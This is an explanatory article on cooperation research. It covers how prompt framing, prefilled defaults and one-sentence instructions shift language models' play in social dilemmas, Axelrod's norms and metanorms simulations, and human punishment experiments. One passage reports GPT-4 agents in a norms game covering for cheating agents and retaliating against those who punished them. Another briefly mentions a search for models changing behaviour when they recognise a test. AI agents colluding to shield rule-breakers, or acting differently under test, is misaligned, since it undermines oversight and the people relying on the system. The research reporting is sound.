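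Across 15 models, 61 per cent of the games ended in the outcome with the highest combined payoff. The share was 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma scenarios and 77 per cent in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2 per cent.

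The researchers then added the payoffs to the story as numbers. In the 14 models they tested both ways, the share of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points, and play that matched a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7 points. The story had already conveyed which outcomes each side preferred, so the numbers gave neither player a new reason to defect, but they did make the text look more like a game theory exercise.

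The average combines three kinds of response. The share of best outcomes fell by 15 to 30 percentage points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Removing the story had a much larger effect. When Cobben and colleagues gave the models 490 prisoner's dilemmas as bare payoffs, play matched the Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, 91 per cent of the time on average. But removing a story removes facts as well as framing. An arms race, for example, endangers civilians whom the payoff table leaves out, so a model that gives weight to them loses a reason to hold back when the story is removed. Adding numbers to an intact story tests framing more cleanly, and it had a smaller effect.

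### A number that is already filled in

A frame can be as small as a prefilled value in a form. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) studied how a model responds when the prompt shows it a choice that someone has already made for it.

One of their games was a common-pool resource. Four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared stock, and every token is worth less the more the group takes. If a player takes *x* and the whole group takes *X*, the player earns

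*x* × (2.3 − 0.025*X*).

The group does best when each player takes 11.5 and earns about 13.2. If each player takes the amount that is best for them given what the others take, all four end up taking 18.4 and earning about 8.5. If all four take 26, each loses 7.8. The researchers chose 26 as one of their pre-filled values because no theory of the game recommends it, so a model that picks it is probably following the value on the form.

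The other game was a public goods game with a threshold. Each of the four players starts with 50 units and can contribute up to 30. The group must contribute at least 60 in total, so a fair share is 15. If they reach the threshold, all players keep the rest of their money. If not, they lose nine-tenths of it.

Most experiments count a model's answers over many runs. Montero-Porras and colleagues instead read off the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer. They define the *net pull* of a default value *d* as

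P(*d* when the prompt shows *d* as the default) − P(*d* when the prompt shows no default).

A net pull of 0 means that showing the default number did not change how likely the model was to choose it. A value near 1 means the default led the model to a choice it would almost never have made otherwise, and a negative value means the default made the model less likely to choose that number.

Two prompts gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, a default of 26 and said it was free to choose. The model chose 26 with probability 0.90 when the prompt said it "may keep it or choose another", but with probability 0.00 when the prompt said "select whatever number you prefer". The default's net pull is the probability of choosing 26 minus the probability of choosing it when no default is shown. That baseline is the same for both prompts, so the rewording alone changed the net pull by 0.90.

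The researchers tried four such sentences on seven models. These are the average net pulls:

| Key words in the sentence | Common-pool game | Threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| "you can change it if you want" | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "you may keep it or choose another" | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "select whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests" | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The only pattern that holds in both games is that inviting the model to pick whatever it prefers weakens the default. In the common-pool game, this happened with all six default values, including 11, which is close to the best choice for the group. The invitation therefore weakens helpful defaults as well as harmful ones.

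Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the model tested, but their results only partly support this. In the threshold game, Gemma 4 31B had a net pull of zero under all four wordings, while GPT-5.4 Mini's stayed between 0.55 and 0.66. In the common-pool game, however, Gemma followed defaults readily, with a pull of 0.61 even under the plainest wording. Neither the model nor the wording seems to predict much without the other, and the game also seems to matter.

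People follow defaults as well. In a matching experiment with human players, a default of 11 lowered the average first-round choice by 1.5 tokens and a default of 23 raised it by 5.4. The models' choices shifted by 5.5 and 3.3 tokens, so they followed the cooperative default much more than people did and the greedy one less. The human effect faded over later rounds, but the models made only one decision, so it is unknown whether theirs would fade too. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and an agent with time to reason might notice that 26 is a bad choice.

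### Sentences that tell a model what to want

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, went further and added sentences that hardly count as frames. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1) and neutral option names (L and R). They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible results of a round. The answers give a complete strategy for a player who remembers only the previous round.

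With the neutral prompt, four of the five models cooperated every time in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41 of 50 trials. All five then showed forms of reciprocity. They kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and all but Llama 3.3 70B always defected after a partner had exploited them.

Adding one sentence was enough to change how the models played. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to defecting almost constantly. When told to "be a saint", four of them cooperated whatever their partner had done. Milder sentences also changed their play. After "think about winning", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected almost every time, while Llama switched to cooperating until its partner defected.

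The most revealing sentence is "maximize your own number of points". The neutral prompt had already told the models that their reward was the total number of points they collected, so the sentence only emphasized an existing goal. Yet Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from reciprocity to almost constant defection, which was not even a good way to maximize points. Steady cooperation earns 3 points a round. Over a long game, constant defection would earn no more than that against any of the strategies the five models used under the neutral prompt, and less against three of them.

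Changes that should have affected how the models played sometimes did not. Pal and colleagues varied the chance that the game would end after each round from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. A player who expects fewer rounds has less reason to protect a partnership, but Claude and Llama played the same way regardless. When the researchers announced that there would be exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one.

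Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, report a similar result when comparing models with people. Human players in an earlier experiment cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner over 100 rounds, but only 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing. Of five small open models, Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. Phi reversed the human pattern, cooperating 28 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing ones. The evidence is thin, since each model seems to have played only one 100-round game in each version. The changing-partner version also paired the model with an agent that had no memory, so the description of the partner was not the only difference. Still, the results fit with those of Pal and colleagues.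 Some models barely respond to facts that change the incentives, even though they respond strongly to changes in wording alone.

### Three explanations

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (lead author Joel Leibo, Google DeepMind) offers one explanation for why a story or a stray number would change what a model does. It proposes that people decide by *predictive pattern completion*, in which the brain samples a likely next step given what has happened so far, much as a language model samples a likely next word. What counts as likely depends on the setting, because behaviour that suits an office does not suit a family dinner. The theory deliberately describes people and AI systems in the same terms. Under this theory, a frame is part of the pattern the model completes, so a model told about rival sellers does what fits a story about rival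 sellers. Much of what the model draws on may be implicit norms, the theory's term for norms that people can apply but could not write down as a rule, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

A simpler explanation is that the models are obeying the prompt. Developers train models to do what a prompt asks, so a model may treat "you are competing" as a request to compete and a pre-filled 26 as a request to enter 26.

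The remaining explanation is recall. The prisoner's dilemma is covered in many textbooks, and the experiments with people have been published too. A model may recognise the game and reproduce the textbook solution, or recognise the experiment and reproduce its result. If so, its sensitivity to framing reflects its training data more than how it would act in a new situation.

Obedience explains some of what Pal and colleagues saw, since "exploit the other agent" is an order. It explains the effects of descriptions less well. In the joint-enemy story, the prompt presents cooperation as the way to defeat the enemy, so an obedient model should have cooperated at least as much as before, but GPT-4 cooperated 24 points less with another copy of itself. Obedience would also predict the strongest pull towards a default from "the system suggests", the wording closest to an instruction. That wording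 tied for the strongest pull in the common-pool game and came third of four in the threshold game. And a model that was only following the instruction to "maximize your own number of points" would have had no good reason to abandon a profitable partnership. Constant defection looks more like playing the part of a selfish person, as the pattern-completion account would predict.

Recall explains why bare payoffs lead to mutual defection, the textbook answer to a one-shot dilemma, and why adding numbers to a story pushes play in the same direction. It can also explain why the models in the repeated game mostly used strategies that already have names in the literature. Claude kept to one of these, Forgiver, even though Pal and colleagues calculate that it stops being an equilibrium as soon as the game has any chance of ending. That looks more like repeating a known answer than working one out.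 But the 490 dilemmas were newly written, so a model that defected in them may have calculated that defection had the higher payoff. Cobben and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of four models and found that payoff maximisation came up more often in games that ended badly, which suggests calculation in at least some cases.

Recall cannot easily explain the results from prompts with no well-known counterpart. Several models took 26 tokens with a probability above 0.9, although nobody recommends that number and the human experiment used defaults of 11 and 23. GPT-4's response to the joint enemy also differed from the human result it might have recalled. Cobben and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass it, and found them in only 0.34 per cent of cases. That is reassuring, although a model can recognise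 a test without writing that down.

The best single piece of evidence for pattern completion is that GPT-4 cooperated almost perfectly in the war story but was reluctant to rig a bid. Both stories describe rivals, neither specifies which option to choose, and the payoffs are the same. The stories differ in which option a decent person would think appropriate. However, this evidence comes from one old model, and the joint-enemy result is also hard for this account to explain, since people did not find cooperation less appropriate there. Montero-Porras and colleagues say that their design cannot identify the mechanism. A better test would use newly invented stories, separately vary how competitive the language is and who gets hurt by cooperation, and tell half of the models to ignore the story. If models are merely obeying the prompt, the instruction to ignore the story should remove the effect.

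### Whether framing is a usable lever

A friendly description is a poor choice as the only safeguard for cooperation in a group of agents. A sentence that seems too minor to review can remove the effect of a default, a new version of the model may respond differently, and anyone else who can write to an agent's prompt can add another frame. Labels have unreliable effects on people too, as the mixed record of the Community Game shows, but a careless edit to a prompt can change the behaviour of every agent that uses it at once.

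Richer descriptions do not solve this problem. Cobben and colleagues added text to their scenarios saying that players could exchange messages, sign contracts or follow a trusted mediator's advice. Adding the mediator raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62 per cent. In Chicken, however, models often drove straight on when told that the other side would give way, and collisions rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages.

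Framing is more useful when the designer controls the whole prompt, tests the exact wording on the exact model, and tests again after changing either. Even then, knowing about framing effects may help most by showing designers what to avoid. A designer can leave out a pre-filled value that would do harm if every agent accepted it, or offer fewer options, since defaults influenced the models less when they could choose only 0, 15 or 30. A designer can also check what "cooperate" would mean for people outside the group before encouraging it.

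Retaliation by other agents is harder to remove by editing a prompt. A one-sentence instruction can make an agent exploit its partners, but it does not change their prompts. The people who defected against GPT-4 in the first round lost money under all three stories, because GPT-4 responded to what they had done.

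## Axelrod's norms game: who punishes those who do not punish?

A player who retaliates against a single partner, as GPT-4 did, may get better treatment from that partner later. In a group, one member bears the burden of punishing, while everyone benefits from any better behaviour that follows. Each member therefore does best by leaving punishment to others, which economists call second-order free-riding. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to study whether a norm can survive this problem.

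### The rules of the game

Axelrod's simulation has 20 agents, which are simple programs that neither learn nor remember. Each agent has a boldness, which is its willingness to defect, and a vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a defector it has seen. Both traits take one of eight values (0/7, 1/7 and so on up to 7/7), set at random at the start.

In each round, every agent gets one opportunity to defect:

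1. The program draws a chance of being seen, *S*, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than *S*.
3. If it defects, each of the other 19 agents sees this with probability *S*.
4. Each agent that saw it decides whether to punish, with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.

The payoffs are as follows:

| Event | Effect on payoff |
|---|---|
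| Defecting | +3 |
| Another agent defects | −1 |
| Receiving a punishment | −9 |
| Punishing someone | −2 |

This is a social dilemma. If all 20 agents defected and nobody punished, each would gain 3 and lose 19, ending the round at −16. If nobody defected, each would get 0.

Each generation lasts four rounds, after which agents reproduce according to their total payoffs. An agent leaves two copies if its total is at least one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the payoffs are) above the average, none if it is at least one standard deviation below, and one otherwise. Axelrod kept the population at 20 but did not specify how. When Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, they restored the population to 20 by adding or removing agents at random. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of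 flipping during copying. The population has 120 digits in total, so about one mutation occurs per generation.

### Why punishment dies out

Suppose an agent defects when *S* is 0.5 and the others all have a vengefulness of 2/7. On average 9.5 agents see it, 2.7 of them punish it, and it loses about 24 points for a gain of 3. In general, if the others have vengefulness *V*, the defector's expected payoff is

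3 − 9 × 19 × *S* × *V* = 3 − 171*SV*.

Defection lowers a player's expected score once *SV* is above 3/171, or about 0.018. If the chance of being seen is one half, a vengefulness of about 0.035 is enough. Even the lowest nonzero vengefulness, 1/7, deters any defection with more than a 12 per cent chance of being seen.

Even a little vengefulness has a large effect, but the agents that have it lose points by punishing. In a population where everyone always defects, each agent sees 9.5 defections in an average round. A fully vengeful agent loses 19 points punishing them, and even one with a vengefulness of 1/7 loses 2.7. The punisher gains nothing directly, because the defection has already happened and the defector does not learn from the penalty. Punishment works only by reducing the number of copies bold agents leave, which helps every agent in the next generation equally.

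Agents leave more copies when they score above the average. Each punishment takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the defector, which lowers the average of the 20 agents by 0.55. The lower average offsets part of the punisher's loss, so the punisher loses a net 1.45 points relative to the average. Agents that punish less therefore tend to leave more copies, and once vengefulness is low enough, bold agents do too.

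Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each and got three different outcomes, but concluded that the norm should usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. In a mathematical analysis, they found only one stable state, in which every agent has a boldness of 1 and a vengefulness of 0.

### Punishing the agents that do not punish

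Axelrod's solution was a metanorm, a norm that agents who fail to punish a defector should be punished. In the metanorms game, when an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the 18 agents other than that agent and the defector notices with probability *S* again. An agent that notices punishes the non-punisher with a probability equal to its vengefulness, the trait that also controls its punishment of defectors. As with punishing a defector, this lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the punished agent's by 9.

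An agent that ignores a defection now saves 2 points but expects to lose

9 × 18 × *S* × *V* = 162*SV*.

For this choice alone, punishing has the higher expected payoff whenever *SV* is above 1/81, or about 0.012. With random starting traits, *V* averages one half, so an agent that sees a defection is better off punishing it if *S* is above 0.025. Vengefulness is therefore advantageous in most situations, and boldness soon falls. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs, which again lasted 100 generations each.

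Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough. His model does not explain where a metanorm comes from, because he built it into the rules, along with the link between punishing defectors and punishing non-punishers. Without that link, an agent could punish defectors, escape all penalties and still free-ride by leaving others to punish non-punishers.

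### What happened after 100 generations

Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times as well. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but over hundreds of thousands of generations it usually collapsed. Starting conditions made no difference in the long run, because mutation can eventually take the population from any state to any other.

Their analysis found two stable states in this game. One is the familiar collapse. In the other, every agent is fully vengeful and has a boldness of 4/169, or about 0.024. (The figure differs from 3/171 because evolution depends on doing better than others. A defector gains 3 while costing each other agent 1 point for the harm and, on average, 2*S* for punishing, so its advantage is 4 − 169*S*.)

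The good state is vulnerable when boldness becomes very low. Agents then defect only when hardly anyone is likely to see, and an agent that ignores a defection is just as unlikely to be caught. At an *S* of 0.005, for example, ignoring a defection saves 2 points and carries an expected penalty of only 0.81, so forgiving agents do better than vengeful ones.

The simulation has an even simpler version of this problem, since boldness can only be a multiple of 1/7. At a boldness of 0 nobody defects, so vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's payoff and can drift up or down by chance. Suppose vengefulness *V* is below about a quarter when a mutation produces an agent with a boldness of 1/7. That agent defects only when *S* is below 1/7, so *S* averages 1/14 when it defects. Its expected penalty of 171 × 1/14 × *V* is then less than the 3 points it gains, and defection spreads.

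Several of Axelrod's choices had hidden this. His mutation rate was high enough to keep reintroducing defectors before vengefulness could drift far. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the rate to a tenth of his, the norm collapsed much sooner. It also collapsed sooner under three other ways of choosing which agents to copy, such as picking two at random and keeping the one with the higher payoff. All three let the population change more from one generation to the next.

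The penalties were also extreme. An agent can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but can lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo thought it unrealistic to punish bystanders as harshly as offenders, since people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness. They divided by ten both the points an agent loses by punishing a non-punisher and the points the non-punisher loses. An agent that ignores a defection then loses 16.2*SV* points instead of 162*SV*, so *SV* has to exceed 0.12 before punishing is worthwhile. With this change, the norm collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed.

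No real society plays one unchanging game for a million generations. Galan and Izquierdo reply that nothing in the model fixes how much real time a generation represents. The quick collapse under milder penalties is the more damaging result because it does not depend on the long run.

### Conditions that keep the norm alive

Surprisingly, when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost every run. With the larger gain, boldness settles at 11/169 instead of 4/169, so agents defect more often and in situations where others are more likely to see them. Agents that fail to punish are then caught more often, which keeps vengefulness high. Reducing the penalty for defecting had a similar effect. A norm that people sometimes break may therefore be more secure than one that nobody has broken for years, at least where enforcers are themselves under pressure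 to enforce it.

The pattern of contacts also affects whether the norm holds. In Axelrod's game everyone can see everyone else, which is unlikely in a large group. *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks* (Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi, 2011) placed 50 agents on about 6,000 different networks and let them punish only their neighbours. An agent could punish a non-punisher only if it was linked to both the non-punisher and the defector, so that the three formed a triangle. The norm did better in networks with more triangles for the same number of links, and worse in networks with more links for the same number of triangles. This makes sense because each link exposes an agent to more defections, and punishing them lowers its own payoff, while a triangle adds a witness who can punish it for not punishing. In one example network the norm was in place 95 per cent of the time, and in another it had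 collapsed 95 per cent of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether a single trait must control both an agent's willingness to punish defectors and its willingness to punish those who do not punish. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm was unlikely to last without this link. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* supports them, finding that the willingness to punish non-punishers evolves towards its minimum unless it is tied to the willingness to punish defectors. But *The evolution of metanorms*, a separate replication that broadly supported Axelrod, found that norms could emerge with separate traits and that enforcement was more efficient that way. The argument for the link is strong in principle, because an agent that does not punish non-punishers keeps a higher payoff at no risk. The replication suggests that this advantage may sometimes be too small to matter.

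Metanorms are also difficult to use in a real computer system, such as a file-sharing network whose members are tempted to download without uploading. To copy successful strategies, agents need access to other agents' private strategies, which such a system would not normally provide. In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) therefore replaced evolution with agents that learn from their own rewards, and allowed an agent to punish a non-punisher only if it had seen the original defection. In later work, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues found that an adaptive form of learning eliminated violations in networks where a few agents have far more links than the rest.

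Punishers can also share the work. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that people often punish free-riders together, and do so when it is worthwhile, whereas most models have each punisher act alone. They found that coordinated punishment can spread even when few members of a group practise it. Agents in Axelrod's game cannot coordinate in this way because they cannot tell whether anyone else is going to punish.

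### Cooperation, or anything else

All these results concern a norm that benefits the group. In 1992 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson published a mathematical model with a wider conclusion, stated in the paper's title, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

Their model also shows the limits of ordinary punishment. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise it, punishers may spread at first if they personally gain more from punishing than they lose by it, but they cannot become more than moderately common, because members who cooperate without punishing benefit from the same good behaviour and lose less.

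Boyd and Richerson described "moralistic" strategies that escape this limit. A moralist follows the rule and punishes anyone who breaks it, anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker, and anyone who fails to punish such a non-punisher. A member of a moralistic group therefore cannot safely stop enforcing at any level. Once moralists are common, each member does best by complying and punishing, provided that the penalties are a greater burden than compliance and enforcement together.

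That condition does not depend on whether the rule is useful. Using Axelrod's numbers, suppose that the forbidden act still earns 3 points but no longer hurts anyone. A defector's advantage over a group of full punishers falls from 4 − 169*S* to 3 − 169*S*, and boldness settles at 3/169 instead of 4/169. As long as everyone else keeps punishing, agents obey this useless rule slightly more often than the useful one.

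Punishment can therefore explain why a group keeps its norms, but not why it has good ones. Members may enforce a rule energetically and disapprove of anyone who does not enforce it, but this is not evidence that the rule helps them.

### Language models play the norms game

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, replaced Axelrod's agents with seven copies of GPT-4 that could talk to one another. Each agent chose between taking a test, which gave a score of about 50, and cheating, which added an average of 30. The program announced the scores and revealed who had cheated. In the discussion that followed, an agent could name another and give up 20 points to take 90 from it. Each prompt described boldness and vengefulness and set the agent's level of each, such as "5 out of 7".

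The researchers compared groups with high and low levels of each trait and ran each combination ten times. Agents punished most when both traits were high, but even then some groups never punished. In two of these ten runs, almost everyone cheated and the agents that punished cheating were punished for it. The other agents judged that punishing cheats when everyone was cheating disrupted order. In two further runs, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent that had punished another cheat. Its written reasoning described a strategy of protecting other agents that cheated.

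Horiguchi and colleagues describe the punishment of punishers as a type of metanorm that emerged from discussion. It works in the opposite direction from Axelrod's metanorm, which penalises agents that let cheating pass. The researchers claim in their abstract that the agents developed norms for punishing those who do not punish cheating, but in their results they describe no case of an agent losing points for failing to punish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim without qualification. Anagnou and Salge repeat it too, though they also describe the runs in which punishers were punished.

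The payoffs may explain part of what happened. Horiguchi and colleagues multiply Axelrod's payoffs by ten but list no harm to other agents from cheating. A group in which everyone cheats and nobody punishes would average about 80 points each, compared with 50 if everyone were honest. With these payoffs there is no social dilemma, so the game is a poor test of whether agents can solve one. An agent that objected to punishment in a group of cheats was defending the arrangement that gave everyone the most points. This is a small example of Boyd and Richerson's "anything else", in which group pressure protects the conduct that a norm is supposed to prevent.

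GPT-4's training data probably also included discussions of Axelrod's work, and the prompt used his terms for the two traits. A model told that its vengefulness is 5 out of 7 may act vengefully just because it is following the prompt. Recall is a less likely explanation for the reversed metanorm, since Axelrod's paper would have suggested the opposite. But human writing describes many groups that punish informers, so the agents may still have learned the pattern from training data.

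Horiguchi and colleagues then let the traits evolve over 40 generations, doubling the two highest-scoring agents each time and removing the two lowest. Average boldness and vengefulness circled around middling values. In another version, short written personalities replaced the numbers, and the language model rephrased them from one generation to the next. Cheating stayed common in one of five trials and soon disappeared in two others, partly because the trials started with different personalities. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations were too few and too short to show what his model usually does, and these trials are even weaker evidence of a long-term tendency.

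A 2025 experiment did include Axelrod's kind of metanorm. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight agents running on Llama 3 70B share restaurant bills, so that anyone who ordered the expensive meal passed most of the extra cost on to the others. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies adapted from Boyd and Richerson:

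- Moralists ordered the cheap meal and punished both defectors and non-punishers.
- Cooperator-punishers ordered the cheap meal and punished only defectors.
- Easy-going cooperators ordered the cheap meal and never punished.
- Reluctant cooperators ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them.

After each meal an agent compared its score with that of another agent chosen at random, and adopted the other's strategy with probability

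1 / (1 + e^−(other's score − own score)).

An agent whose counterpart was 2 points ahead would switch strategies 88 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated that a punishment cost the punisher 1 point and the target 3 or 6, the reluctant cooperators disappeared and the two punishing strategies took over. When the prompt let the model decide the costs, reluctant cooperators took over, in one case by the second meal, probably because the model chose penalties too small to outweigh the benefit of the expensive meal.

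The agents carried out their assigned strategies accurately, but they did not invent the metanorm, and a formula decided how strategies spread. The experiment therefore tests whether a language model can play the parts in Boyd and Richerson's model more than whether it would develop such norms itself. Each of the six conditions had only one run of ten meals, and in two of them agents were still switching between the moralist and cooperator-punisher strategies at the end. Once nobody defects, the two strategies earn the same, and the formula gives an agent a 50 per cent chance of switching when scores are equal. The same kind of drift undid Axelrod's norm, but these runs ended before it could do any damage. Easy-going cooperators could not have returned to exploit the drift either, because agents could only copy strategies still in use.

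Models given the option to punish but no strategy to follow may not use it well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that such models often punished the wrong players and that cooperation did not improve.

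## Paying to punish free-riders: people and reasoning models

In Axelrod's simulation, chance and evolution set how vengeful each agent was. People decide whether to spend money on punishing someone, and many do so even when they have nothing to gain. Fehr and Gächter (1999) showed this in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, in which 112 students played a public goods game and could pay to reduce one another's earnings.

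### What free-riding gains and what it costs to stop

The payoffs are the ones that Bernold and colleagues later used under four different names: groups of four, 20 units each, and 0.4 units back to every member for each unit paid into the common fund. A player therefore earns

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 units. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Compared with full contribution, the free-rider gains 12 units and each of the others loses 8.

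In the punishment version, players see what each of the others contributed and can then pay to reduce anyone's earnings. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), each unit spent takes 3 from the target. Spending 4 units cancels the free-rider's gain of 12, so the others have to spend at least 5 to make free-riding a loss.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round, and points became more expensive the more a player gave to the same person. One point cost 1 unit, two cost 2, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. Three points would reduce the free-rider's earnings from 44 units to 30.8, slightly less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. Those points would cost 3 units in total if each of the other three players gave one, but 4 if one player gave all three.

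If the free-rider contributes fully in the next round, each of the other players gains 8 units, whether or not they helped to punish. This is the second-order free-riding problem that Axelrod's metanorm was meant to solve. A player who pays the full cost of punishing may still come out ahead if the group stays together, but if it splits up after each round, any improvement benefits strangers. A purely selfish player would then never punish, so nobody would have reason to fear punishment, and the option to punish should make no difference.

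### What Fehr and Gächter found

The option to punish made a large difference. Every participant played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied between participants. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

| Groups | Without punishment, all rounds | With punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
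| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four people throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions commonly fall over repeated rounds when there is no punishment. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute this to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people want to match the others but contribute slightly less, and these shortfalls accumulate. If everyone gave 80 per cent of the previous round's average, a starting average of 10 units would fall to about 1.3 by the tenth round.

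With punishment, 82.5 per cent of players in the fixed groups contributed everything in the last round. The reshuffled groups never settled on a common standard. Their average stayed around 12, but individual contributions ranged from nothing to the full 20.

When the experimenters introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions rose in the next round, before anyone had used it. Players evidently expected others to punish low contributors, which they did. The further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more punishment points that player received. In the fixed groups, 89 per cent of punished players who had not contributed everything gave more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 units.

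Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to rule out selfish reasons for punishing. The software hid players' identities from round to round, so they could not build reputations. In two extra sessions, nobody met the same person twice, and punishment and contributions were similar to those in the other reshuffled groups. Players punished even in the last round, when no future cooperation was at stake. The instructions used neutral terms such as "project" and "points" rather than describing free-riding as wrong.

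The researchers think anger drives the punishment. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 units. When the rest of the group had given between 14 and 18, the median anger rating was 6 out of 7. When the others had given between 3 and 7, it was 4. Because the situation was imagined, these answers don't prove that anger caused the punishment in the experiment. They suggest that people judge a contribution by what others gave, as one would expect if they were enforcing a norm.

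### Whether punishment pays

Higher contributions do not necessarily make a group richer. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40 per cent less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment began to earn more than those without it in the fourth round, and reshuffled groups did so in the ninth. By the last round, the gain was about 20 per cent in fixed groups and 10 per cent in reshuffled ones. Without the cost of punishment, contributions in that round would have produced gains of about 41 and 30 per cent. Punishment therefore used up about half of the potential gain in fixed groups and two-thirds in reshuffled ones.

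In Herrmann and colleagues' game, each unit a player spends on punishment takes three units from the target, so the group loses four in total. Each extra unit contributed adds only 0.6 to the group's total earnings, so the punishment has to bring in about seven extra units over the rest of the game before the group breaks even. This is much easier in a long game, where a player who has learned to contribute keeps doing so and the others rarely have to punish again. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the net gain from punishment as low and, citing a 2008 experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, adds that punishing paid off only after many rounds.

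Even in a long game, punishment may not raise group earnings if people can retaliate. Fehr and Gächter's players never learned who had punished them, but neighbours or colleagues would usually find out. Engelmann and Nikiforakis let players choose from a wide range of punishment strategies, including retaliation. When nobody could retaliate, groups earned more than they did without a punishment option. When players could retaliate, the researchers found no evidence that group earnings rose over time compared with the version without punishment.

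Whether punishment raises cooperation also depends on who is playing. *Norms of Punishment* (Bortolotti, Casari and Pancotto, 2014) compared students with members of the general population from the same area. Punishment raised cooperation only among the students, who cooperated less than the general population without it and more with it.

### Punishing the people who contribute

Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Each group of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which is called antisocial punishment. In some cities, it was about as harsh as the punishment of free-riders. The table shows average contributions for the four cities with the most antisocial punishment, followed by the four with the least.

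| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. Once they could punish, the Boston students contributed almost twice as much as the Muscat students. The cities differed much more in how harshly players punished contributors, known as antisocial punishment, than in how harshly they punished free-riders. Across the 16 cities, average contributions in the punishment game were lower where antisocial punishment was higher (rank correlation −0.90). Punishment raised contributions at least weakly in 11 cities and had no significant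 effect in the other five.

Antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute, because a player who gives more may still lose money. In cities where it was common, free-riders responded less to punishment. Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players who were punished more in one round gave more antisocial punishment in the next, and this effect was clear in seven of the cities. They did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was a high contributor.

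Some punishment classified as antisocial may not be antisocial in intent. Herrmann and colleagues count punishment as antisocial whenever the person punished gave at least as much as the punisher, such as when a player who gave 3 units punishes someone who gave 4. They acknowledge that this player may have wanted everyone to give more.

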